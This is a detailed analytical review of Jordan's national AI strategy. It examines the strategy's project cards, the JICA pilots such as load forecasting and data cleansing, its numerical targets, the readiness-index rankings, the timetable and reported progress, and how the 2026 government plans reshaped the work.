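The same system could predict how many pupils will stop attending because of their family's economic circumstances, partly from data about their siblings. Forecasts for an area could help the Education Ministry decide where to direct support. Predictions about a particular child are riskier, because teachers might expect less of a pupil whose older brother left school. The card does not specify who would see the predictions or what help would follow.

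Card 37 is the weakest of the education and health projects. The Education Ministry would use AI and data analysis to measure teachers' performance from their pupils' average results, by subject and grade, and compile the results for schools, districts, regions and the whole country. These averages depend on the pupils a teacher starts with as well as the teaching. Without earlier results for the same pupils, which the card does not require, a good teacher in a poor district could score below an ordinary one in a rich district. Teachers would also have a reason to avoid struggling pupils and teach to the test.

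Calculating averages does not require AI, and a more complex model would have the same problem without the earlier results. One of the two indicators is "the level of teacher performance", so the system's own scores would serve as evidence that it works.

### Choosing whom to audit

Under card 66, the Income and Sales Tax Department would review its procedures and build a database that uses AI to direct audits towards taxpayers with a higher risk of evasion. The database would need tax returns, the results of earlier audits and, ideally, independent records of sales. If auditors have mostly examined one type of business, a model trained on their findings will tend to select more businesses of that type. The department could correct for this by choosing some audits at random, but the card does not include this step.

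The order of the projects is also unhelpful, because the department was to build the audit system in 2023 but finish electronic invoicing, a natural source of sales records, only in 2025. The Ministry of Digital Economy and Entrepreneurship's AI page now includes news that the department has implemented AI techniques.

The plan is inconsistent about human review. On card 65, software would flag suspicious entries in computer logs for the expert who normally examines attacks. On card 46, software would identify crop pests from farmers' photographs and give advice "without the need for a human intermediary". A misidentified pest could cost a farmer a crop, so the advice service should at least refer uncertain cases to a specialist.

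### What makes a card an AI project

The strategy has no test for what counts as an AI project, although one of its six targets is a set number of such projects in government. The ministry's AI page describes AI as technology that performs tasks in ways that simulate human abilities and learns over time to make predictions, give recommendations, support decisions or act with some autonomy. A practical test based on this description is whether the project would still do its main job without the part that learns or predicts.

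Four cards show how much the answer varies.

**Electronic invoicing (card 68).** The system records the value of sales across the kingdom to combat tax evasion. According to the card, the project involves AI because the invoices will feed the tax department's revenue system, which will use AI. But the invoicing itself works without AI, and the indicator is the total value of invoices recorded. The ministry's 2025 annual plan lists the second phase under digital transformation, not the AI directorate, and the entry does not mention AI. This is a valuable but ordinary digital project. It may well do more to reduce evasion than the audit model, and it would give that model better data.

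**Bus feeder routes (card 56).** Software would analyse bus movements and passengers' habits, then propose routes and frequencies that bring Amman's rapid bus service closer to small neighbourhoods. Analysis is the main task, so it is reasonable to call this an AI project. Its weakness is that data on current passengers contain little information about people who do not travel by bus because no bus runs near them.

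**Electric-car charging (card 62).** The municipality would install many charging points on the streets. AI would direct drivers to the nearest free one and estimate the wait and charging time. This is mainly a construction project, since drivers could charge their cars without the AI features and the three indicators concern charging points, users and areas covered.

**Water sampling (card 44).** Staff would take samples from dams and send them to a laboratory, and AI would look for patterns in the pollution and predict its causes, its spread and how long the water will remain unfit. The project passes the test in principle because its purpose is prediction, but the samples may be too few and too far apart to train a reliable model. The card does not specify how often staff would take them.

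Thirteen of the 41 applied cards do not mention AI in their aims or description. One of these is the Sanad chatbot, which clearly depends on it. Seven others involve forecasting, statistical modelling or classification that could use AI. The remaining five, as written, are conventional information systems: paperwork reminders, kerbside parking, walking and cycling routes, the traffic control platform and the tax revenue system.

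Mentioning AI is not enough to show that a project uses it, either. In the consultation draft, the card on the nearest government service began with finding a health centre, hospital or vehicle licensing office near a person's home or workplace. The final version begins with "the use of AI technologies", but finding the nearest office is a map search. The only task on the final card that calls for AI is predicting when the office will be least busy.

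### Indicators that the projects cannot deliver

Some cards include targets that depend mainly on other people. The clearest example is card 49, in which the ministry would link data from about ten public bodies to forecast unemployment. The indicator is lower unemployment, but even a perfect forecast would not create jobs, and unemployment could fall for unrelated reasons. Forecast error would be a fair measure.

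The water-quality project has the same problem, since predicting pollution does not stop it. On card 53, the telecommunications regulator would analyse network performance, but the indicators are better service from the companies and wider coverage, which both require the companies to invest. Water loss on card 41 is a more reasonable indicator because the software directs repair crews, though reducing it still depends on having enough crews.

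Other indicators are hard to calculate. The cybersecurity project is measured by the share of attacks that the system catches, which the centre cannot calculate without knowing how many the system missed. The indicators for the three health projects are to be set when the projects start. One of the best indicators, more accurate forecasts of future demand, is on the load-forecasting card.

### Electricity load forecasting in practice

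Card 38 is meant to help operators at the control centre south of Amman decide each day which power stations to run. According to the ministry's annual plan, the model uses past data and weather data to predict both demand and renewable generation. Operators have to make these decisions ahead of time because supply and demand on the grid must stay in balance. Weather makes this harder, because heat increases the use of air conditioning while cloud and wind change the output of renewable plants.

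The card's dates are 2025–2027, but the work began earlier. On 18 April 2024, JICA's team signed a contract with Algebra Intelligence, an energy-monitoring company. The Ministry of Energy and Mineral Resources (2024) reported that 16 local companies had expressed interest and 11 had qualified and submitted bids, which the Japanese side evaluated. Then-minister Ahmad Hanandeh called the project the first pilot under the agreement with Japan and said the partners had chosen it because energy is important to the economy. The energy minister, Saleh Al-Kharabsheh, hoped that better forecasts would help Jordan use more of its renewable capacity.

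By October 2025 the JICA project had delivered a model for predicting loads, according to *Jordan Showcases AI Innovation, Digital Transformation at GITEX Global 2025* (2025), a report by the state news agency, Petra. The report gives no accuracy figures. Outsiders could judge the model if they could compare its average error with that of the operators' previous method, preferably with separate results for heatwaves and holidays, when a bad forecast is most costly. It is also unclear whether the control centre now relies on the model or only tested it.

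### How JICA pilots are chosen and staffed

The load-forecasting contract followed a procedure described in the ministry's brochure on the JICA project. After the steering committee selects a pilot, the project's secretariat asks the public body that will benefit to appoint an official, asks a university to appoint a professor, and writes the terms of reference for the company's tender. The partners then agree on their roles, with technical advice from JICA's experts.

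This arrangement gives the company access to people who know the problem, which small technology contracts often lack. But it is slower than the ministry expected. The brochure gave August 2023 as a provisional start for the pilots, and the first contract came eight months later. Because JICA's team signs the contracts, a successful pilot still needs a Jordanian body to pay for running and updating the system afterwards.

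### The four pilots and their results

According to the ministry's AI page, the project covers four use cases "from the projects of the Jordanian Artificial Intelligence strategy". The annual plan and Petra's report identify the four, which include the farming project and the "Ask Aqaba" tourism assistant.

| Pilot | Company | Closest card | Result announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity load forecasting | Algebra Intelligence | 38 | Model delivered; no accuracy figure |
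| Cleaning government data | Eqra Tech | None | 94.6% match for land records |
| Soil fertility and irrigation | Growtech | 48, in part | Models delivered; no accuracy figure |
| Ask Aqaba | Tarjama | None | Assistant delivered; no figures on accuracy or use |

Only load forecasting closely follows a card. Like card 48, the farming pilot covers soil fertility, but it uses satellite images instead of drones and adds advice on when to irrigate. According to the Ministry of Digital Economy and Entrepreneurship's *A national project to employ artificial intelligence in agriculture and water conservation*, the model combines the images with field data. The developers can use the field data to check whether the satellite readings match the actual soil. The annual plan divides the work into a consultancy stage, which produces a research report and a framework, and an applied stage, which develops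 the model.

Ask Aqaba answers questions about tourism and investment in Arabic and English for the Aqaba Special Economic Zone Authority. Tarjama's sister company was to build it on Pronoia, its own Arabic-centred language model, according to Middle East AI News' *Tarjama&'s Pronoia LLM to power Ask Aqaba assistant*. The assistant is a useful trial run for the Sanad chatbot, since it covers a narrower subject and has less need for personal records. A wrong answer about investment rules could still be expensive for the person who relies on it.

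The data-cleaning pilot has produced the most informative results. It began in December 2024, according to Middle East AI News' *Jordan completes key AI government data cleansing project*, and had two parts. The first covered more than two million records of students who took the Tawjihi, the national secondary school examination, between 1985 and 2004. Conventional methods had linked 92% of them to national identity numbers, and Eqra Tech used AI to complete the linkage. The second reconciled over 2.5 million land records held by the Ministry of Local Administration and the Department of Lands and Survey, with a match rate of 94.6%. The Ministry of Digital Economy and Entrepreneurship's *Closing Ceremony of the “Data Cleansing of the National Data Warehouse Datasets”* reports both percentages but gives no final rate for the examination records.

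A match rate of 94.6% leaves about 135,000 land records unmatched. The rate also does not measure how many matches are correct, and a false match could attach a property to the wrong file. Staff would need to check a random sample by hand to estimate the error rate. Still, this pilot directly addresses a weakness the ministry identified in 2022, that government data were not ready for use, and it could help more of the 41 projects than another chatbot would.

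The cooperation has continued past both the 36 months that JICA (2022) originally planned and the later end date of January 2026. In 2026 the Ministry of Digital Economy and Entrepreneurship announced that it and JICA were inviting Jordanian companies to bid, by 19 April, for a project that would use AI and geographical data to improve tourism infrastructure. Tourism is not one of the strategy's twelve sectors, and the applied cards mention it directly only in the project for walking and cycling routes.

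## Targets, timetable and progress so far

The Ministry of Digital Economy and Entrepreneurship set six numerical targets for the strategy as a whole, in addition to the indicators on the cards. None of the six targets has its own deadline, so all are presumably due by the end of 2027. The English version, *Jordan's Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Plan*, contains usable baselines for only three.

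| Target | Baseline | What would count as success | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% more AI researchers and papers | 584 researchers; 897 papers in 2017–2022 | About 759 researchers and 1,166 papers | No updated count |
| More investment and 50 new AI start-ups | Over 75 AI companies; no investment figure | 50 new companies in operation | No count of new companies |
| 15,000 people trained | None | 15,000 trainees, later 15,000 government employees | Over 3,000 workshop participants; a drive to train 3,000 in one year |
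| Awareness raised in 50 public bodies | None | Not defined | 18 bodies assessed; training planned for 100 |
| AI used in 25 government projects | None | 25 applied projects | 1 to 8 completed by spring 2025, plus JICA's four pilots |
| 20% gain in the readiness index | 80th of 160 countries; score of 44.38 | 64th place, or a score of about 53.3 | 49th of 188 in 2024 |

### Researchers and papers

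The figures for researchers and papers come from the OECD's AI website and Scopus, a database of academic publications. They are provisional because the ministry does not appear to have published the study that was to set the official baseline.

The target for papers could mean a 30% larger total or a 30% higher annual rate. The strategy says the existing 897 papers cover five years, but the period may be six calendar years, so the average is 150–180 a year. If the ministry adds new papers to the old total, it needs only 269 more, which researchers would produce in less than two years without publishing any faster. If it wants a higher rate, they would have to publish roughly 195–235 papers a year, and only that would be evidence that research had grown.

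### Start-ups, companies and students

The start-up target is easier to understand but no easier to check, because the ministry's 2022 count of AI companies did not separate start-ups from older firms. The ministry also promised to increase investment without giving a starting amount or a goal.

The newer figures measure other things, such as the share of technology start-ups that specialise in AI (19%). In September 2026, Al-Maqar quoted Ziad Al-Masri, of the technology industry association int@j, as saying over 60% of Jordanian IT companies build AI into their products and services. An established accounting software company that adds a chatbot would count towards that 60% but not towards the 50 start-ups.

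The government has also promised to support 250 start-ups over five years. If 19% of them worked in AI, that would be about 48, close to the target, but some of those may already exist.

The ministry does not appear to have updated its 2022 count of about 3,000 AI students, an average of 150 per university. At that average, the 27 universities that now have programmes would have about 4,050 students. This is only a rough estimate, because new programmes often start small.

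### From 15,000 trainees to 15,000 government employees

The third target in the strategy's final Arabic text is to train 15,000 people through capacity-building programmes. These could be graduates, researchers, entrepreneurs or officials. The Ministry of Digital Economy and Entrepreneurship's *AI projects* instead gives the strategy's aim as training 15,000 government employees by the end of 2027.

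The change may have come from card 5, which proposed reaching 3,000 public employees a year. That rate would give 15,000 over five years, although the card covers only 2023 and 2024. The new version is easier to deliver because the government can send its own staff on courses. It also leaves out graduates, and the plan's only programme for them is the small retraining one on card 10.

The ministry launched the training drive with the Jordan Design and Development Bureau, which supplies the trainers and holds the courses at its Cyber Shield academy. The aim was to train 3,000 employees from 100 institutions in one year, divided into senior managers, general staff and technical specialists. The announcement is undated, but it names Sami Smeirat as minister. His predecessor was still in office in April 2024, so the drive began after that. This leaves time for at most four yearly rounds of that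 size, or 12,000 people, before the strategy ends.

The ministry could make up the difference by counting the 3,000 or more employees who attended workshops during the readiness assessment, but it is debatable whether they were "trained". Jordan News, citing a ministry statement, reported that the assessment had led to "hundreds" of employees being trained.

Senior officials have a separate six-month programme, paid for by Germany and the European Union. Ammon News' *Prime Ministry holds third AI for government leaders workshop* (2026) reported that it was for secretaries-general and directors-general. Training them is sensible because they can decide whether a ministry adopts a system, but they will add little to the total.

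### Awareness and government projects

The awareness target is low, so the ministry has probably met it or soon will. The strategy does not define what counts as raising awareness in a public body, so one workshop might be enough. The drive's 100 institutions would be twice the number required. The only measured effect is the rise in awareness reported from the readiness assessment.

The target of 25 government projects is more demanding. The plan lists 41 applied projects, so the ministry could drop 16 and still meet the target. By spring 2025 it had completed between one and eight. Adding JICA's four pilots would bring the total to at most 12, not counting any projects finished since. The strategy also does not specify whether a completed trial counts or only a system in daily use.

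The Global Index on Responsible AI, an outside assessment, ranked Jordan 34th in the world in 2026 for the use of AI in public services. Its score of 43.44 was almost 15 points above the regional average. Jordan News reported that the country did especially well in procurement and in training public employees. These results suggest activity in government, but the index does not count projects.

### The readiness index

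The last target depends on a ranking by Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, of how ready governments are to use AI in public services. Jordan rose in every edition from 2021 to 2024.

| Edition | Jordan's rank | Countries ranked | Position from the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 80th | 160 | 50% |
| 2022 | 63rd | 181 | 35% |
| 2023 | 55th | 193 | 28% |
| 2024 | 49th | 188 | 26% |

The strategy calls for a 20% improvement on the Government AI Readiness Index without specifying whether this means rank or score. By rank, the goal is 64th place. In the first week of January 2023, UNIDO's *Jordan improves its position in Government AI Readiness Index 2022* (2023) reported that Jordan had already risen to 63rd. The plan's first year had barely begun, so its projects can have contributed little to the rise. The strategy itself may have helped, since *Jordan ranks 80th globally on 2021 Government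 Artificial Intelligence Readiness Index* (Mustafa, 2022) lists "vision" among the dimensions of the previous edition.

By score, the goal is about 53.3 (44.38 × 1.2). Jordan may well have passed this too, but its rank alone cannot confirm it.

The ministry credited the 2024 result to government efforts that it led, according to The Jordan Times' *Jordan ranks 49th globally in 2024 AI Readiness Index* (2025). The index report offers some support for this, as it mentioned the load-forecasting pilot as a leading initiative, according to the Ministry of Digital Economy and Entrepreneurship's *International Indicators Of Artificial Intelligence*.

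Comparisons across many years are unreliable because the index's method has changed. The 2021 edition used 42 indicators and the 2022 edition used 39. For 2025, Oxford Insights rebuilt the index around six pillars, which Credit Libanais lists as policy capacity, AI infrastructure, governance, development and diffusion, resilience, and public sector adoption. Jordan's rank in the 2025 edition therefore cannot show whether it met a target set on the old scale.

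The new version may also suit Jordan less well. CADE's *Oxford’s Government AI Readiness Index 2025 released* identifies governance, data and skills as the main differences between countries. Jordan is strong in skills, but the responsible AI index ranked it only 61st for trust and safety and 74th for ethics and sustainability.

### The timetable on the cards

The strategy has no overall timetable, but the dates on the cards can be added up.

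| By the end of | Projects due to have started | Projects due to have finished |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 23 | 4 |
| 2024 | 47 | 13 |
| 2025 | 63 | 31 |
| 2026 | 68 | 46 |
| 2027 | 68 | 66 |

The two projects missing from the final total are card 1, the yearly tracking of the strategy, and card 2, the study to be repeated when the strategy ends. Neither has a fixed end date.

More than half of the plan's projects are due in 2026 or 2027, including eight of the Amman municipality's nine. This leaves little time to make up delays before the plan ends.

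### The 15 completed projects

The ministry's only detailed progress report lists 15 projects as completed (22%) and 23 as under way (34%), which leaves 30 that had not started. The ministry prepared the report two years after the launch, so no earlier than November 2024. The Jordan News article on the report is undated but probably appeared in April or May 2025.

The article describes only eight of the 15. It does not give their card numbers, but each has a fairly clear match.

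| Closest card | Dates on the card | What the ministry reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tracking of the strategy | From launch | Automated tracking on a platform called PMTool |
| 3. Readiness of public bodies | 2022 | 18 bodies assessed |
| 7. University programmes | 2025–2026 | AI and related programmes at 27 universities |
| 11. Database of researchers | 2025–2027 | Online platform open for registration |
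| 16. Standards for classifying companies | 2024–2025 | Framework completed with ESCWA |
| 23. Training for AI entrepreneurs | 2024–2025 | 172 entrepreneurs given AI training at a bootcamp |
| 24. Annual hackathon | 2025–2026 | One event on transport in 2024, with nine finalists and five prizes |
| 56. Feeder routes for rapid buses | 2024–2025 | Feeder roads prepared |

The ministry had finished 15 projects, but it was late with at least five of the 13 due by the end of 2024. Of the eight finished projects in the table, only the readiness assessment was due by then. Even if the seven finished projects not in the table were all due by then too, the ministry had finished only eight of the 13.

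The plan also called for 47 projects to have begun by the end of 2024, but the ministry reported 38 as finished or under way. At least three of those 38 (cards 7, 11 and 24) were not due to start until 2025, so at least 12 of the 47 were behind schedule.

The ministry also uses "completed" loosely, and seems to count a project as complete once the responsible body has produced something that fits the card's title. It counted an annual hackathon as completed after one year. The database was open, but the ministry did not say how many AI researchers had registered, which is the card's indicator. For the buses, it reported the preparation of roads but did not describe how software had helped to choose them.

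The company classification is the most useful item on the list because the later incentives depend on it. The ministry finished it on time.

Between the launch and spring 2025, the ministry completed about six projects a year. To finish the other 53 by the end of 2027, it would need to complete about 20 a year. At the earlier pace, it would finish only 31 of the 68 planned projects by then. Some of the 23 projects under way in spring 2025 have probably finished since, so the final total should be higher, but the ministry is very unlikely to complete all 68 on time.

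The ministry does not appear to have published a newer count. In September 2026 the member of parliament Dima Tahboub was still asking for one, along with the amount spent, the returns and the number of institutions that actually use AI, according to Khaberni's *«فرح» والـ68 مشروعًا .. طهبوب تفتح ملف الذكاء الاصطناعي الحكومي* (2026). She first questioned the government in March 2025, and its answer cited the 2020 policy, the strategy and its 68 projects. Tahboub accepted this as evidence of an institutional effort and not just publicity, but objected that the answer on schools and universities counted programmes and trainees without measuring results. Most indicators on the cards don't measure results either, so the ministry may not have had the information she wanted.

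### The risks the ministry foresaw

The strategy lists 12 risks and rates six as high. Several have happened, though not always in the way the ministry expected.

Much of the visible work relies on donors, as the ministry had planned if its own funding fell short. Japan supports the pilots, Germany and the European Union support the training of senior officials, and the World Bank supports the work in schools. The World Bank's $3.5 million grant is meant to pay for assessing whether about 3,500 schools are ready for digital transformation, testing technology and preparing digital content with AI. Without a figure for total spending, it is impossible to say how many of the 30 unstarted projects were waiting for money.

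The ministry rated missing data, inaccurate data and uncooperative data owners as only medium risks. This was probably too low, since most of the applied projects cannot work without usable records. One of JICA's four pilots dealt only with cleaning government data, and data management is again a separate project in the government's plans for 2026–2029.

Slow legislation was a high risk, and the ministry also listed the long time needed to pass laws among the threats to the strategy. The data protection law passed in 2023, but the review of AI-related laws (card 27) is due by the end of 2026, and the government's latest plans still describe such a review as future work.

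The ministry rated the risk of resistance from officials as medium and proposed evaluating ministers and senior officials on how well they carry out national plans. That would have been a strong remedy for late projects, but there is no sign that the ministry applied it to the 68 cards.

The first threat on the ministry's list was constant change in government priorities. In November 2026, *Jordan expects $5b GDP boost from AI and data centers* (Salman, 2026) reported on new investments that Smeirat said had data centres "at the heart". They include a 400-megawatt data centre at Al-Risha, a 200-megawatt AI campus and better AI research facilities for universities. Smeirat expects the projects to add 3.6 billion dinars ($5 billion) to the economy and help double employment in the technology sector.

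The research facilities fit card 13, on research centres. The rest addresses the shortage of computing equipment, which the strategy identified as a weakness but did not assign a project to fix. This is a reasonable correction, but projects such as a hospital queue system or a forecast of school enrolment need more than large data centres.

### How the 2026 plans changed the work

The Ministry of Digital Economy and Entrepreneurship has not published a revised set of cards. Its *الخطة الاستراتيجية 2024-2028* (2026) still includes the AI strategy among the national strategies that guide the ministry's work. Under the plan, a directorate for AI and advanced technologies is responsible for drafting rules, building the supporting ecosystem and encouraging public bodies to adopt AI.

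Much of the new AI work now comes under the government's 2026–2029 programme for modernising the public sector. The programme includes an AI hub, AI agents (software that carries out tasks for a user), frameworks for adopting and governing AI, and a national AI hackathon for the public sector. It also includes raising employees' awareness of AI and data, the subject of card 5, which was due to finish in 2024.

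Other ideas from the cards reappear in the digital transformation strategy for 2026–2028, which has 57 projects of its own. It includes plans for alerts before official documents expire, similar to the reminders on card 30, which were due by the end of 2025. The strategy also includes the more ambitious successor to the Sanad chatbot on card 31. The government also plans test environments for entrepreneurs, mainly for technologies such as self-driving vehicles and drones. The innovation lab on card 22, by contrast, was meant to give entrepreneurs access to data.

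Neither document specifies which of the 68 cards it replaces. A project could therefore count towards two strategies, or the ministry could drop it from the first without announcing it. Some new projects have no card, including Farah, the government's digital spokesperson. Tahboub questioned Farah because it was unclear where its information came from, who was responsible for its mistakes and whether its answers were official policy.

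Projects that move to the digital transformation strategy should at least be easier to supervise. Its project cards distinguish the body in charge of a project from those supporting it, and some have firm numerical goals, such as putting all government services online by the end of 2026. Public bodies must report their progress to a unit in the Prime Ministry, which reports to the cabinet. That unit is closer to the prime minister than the ministry's AI staff are, and better placed to press other ministries that fall behind.
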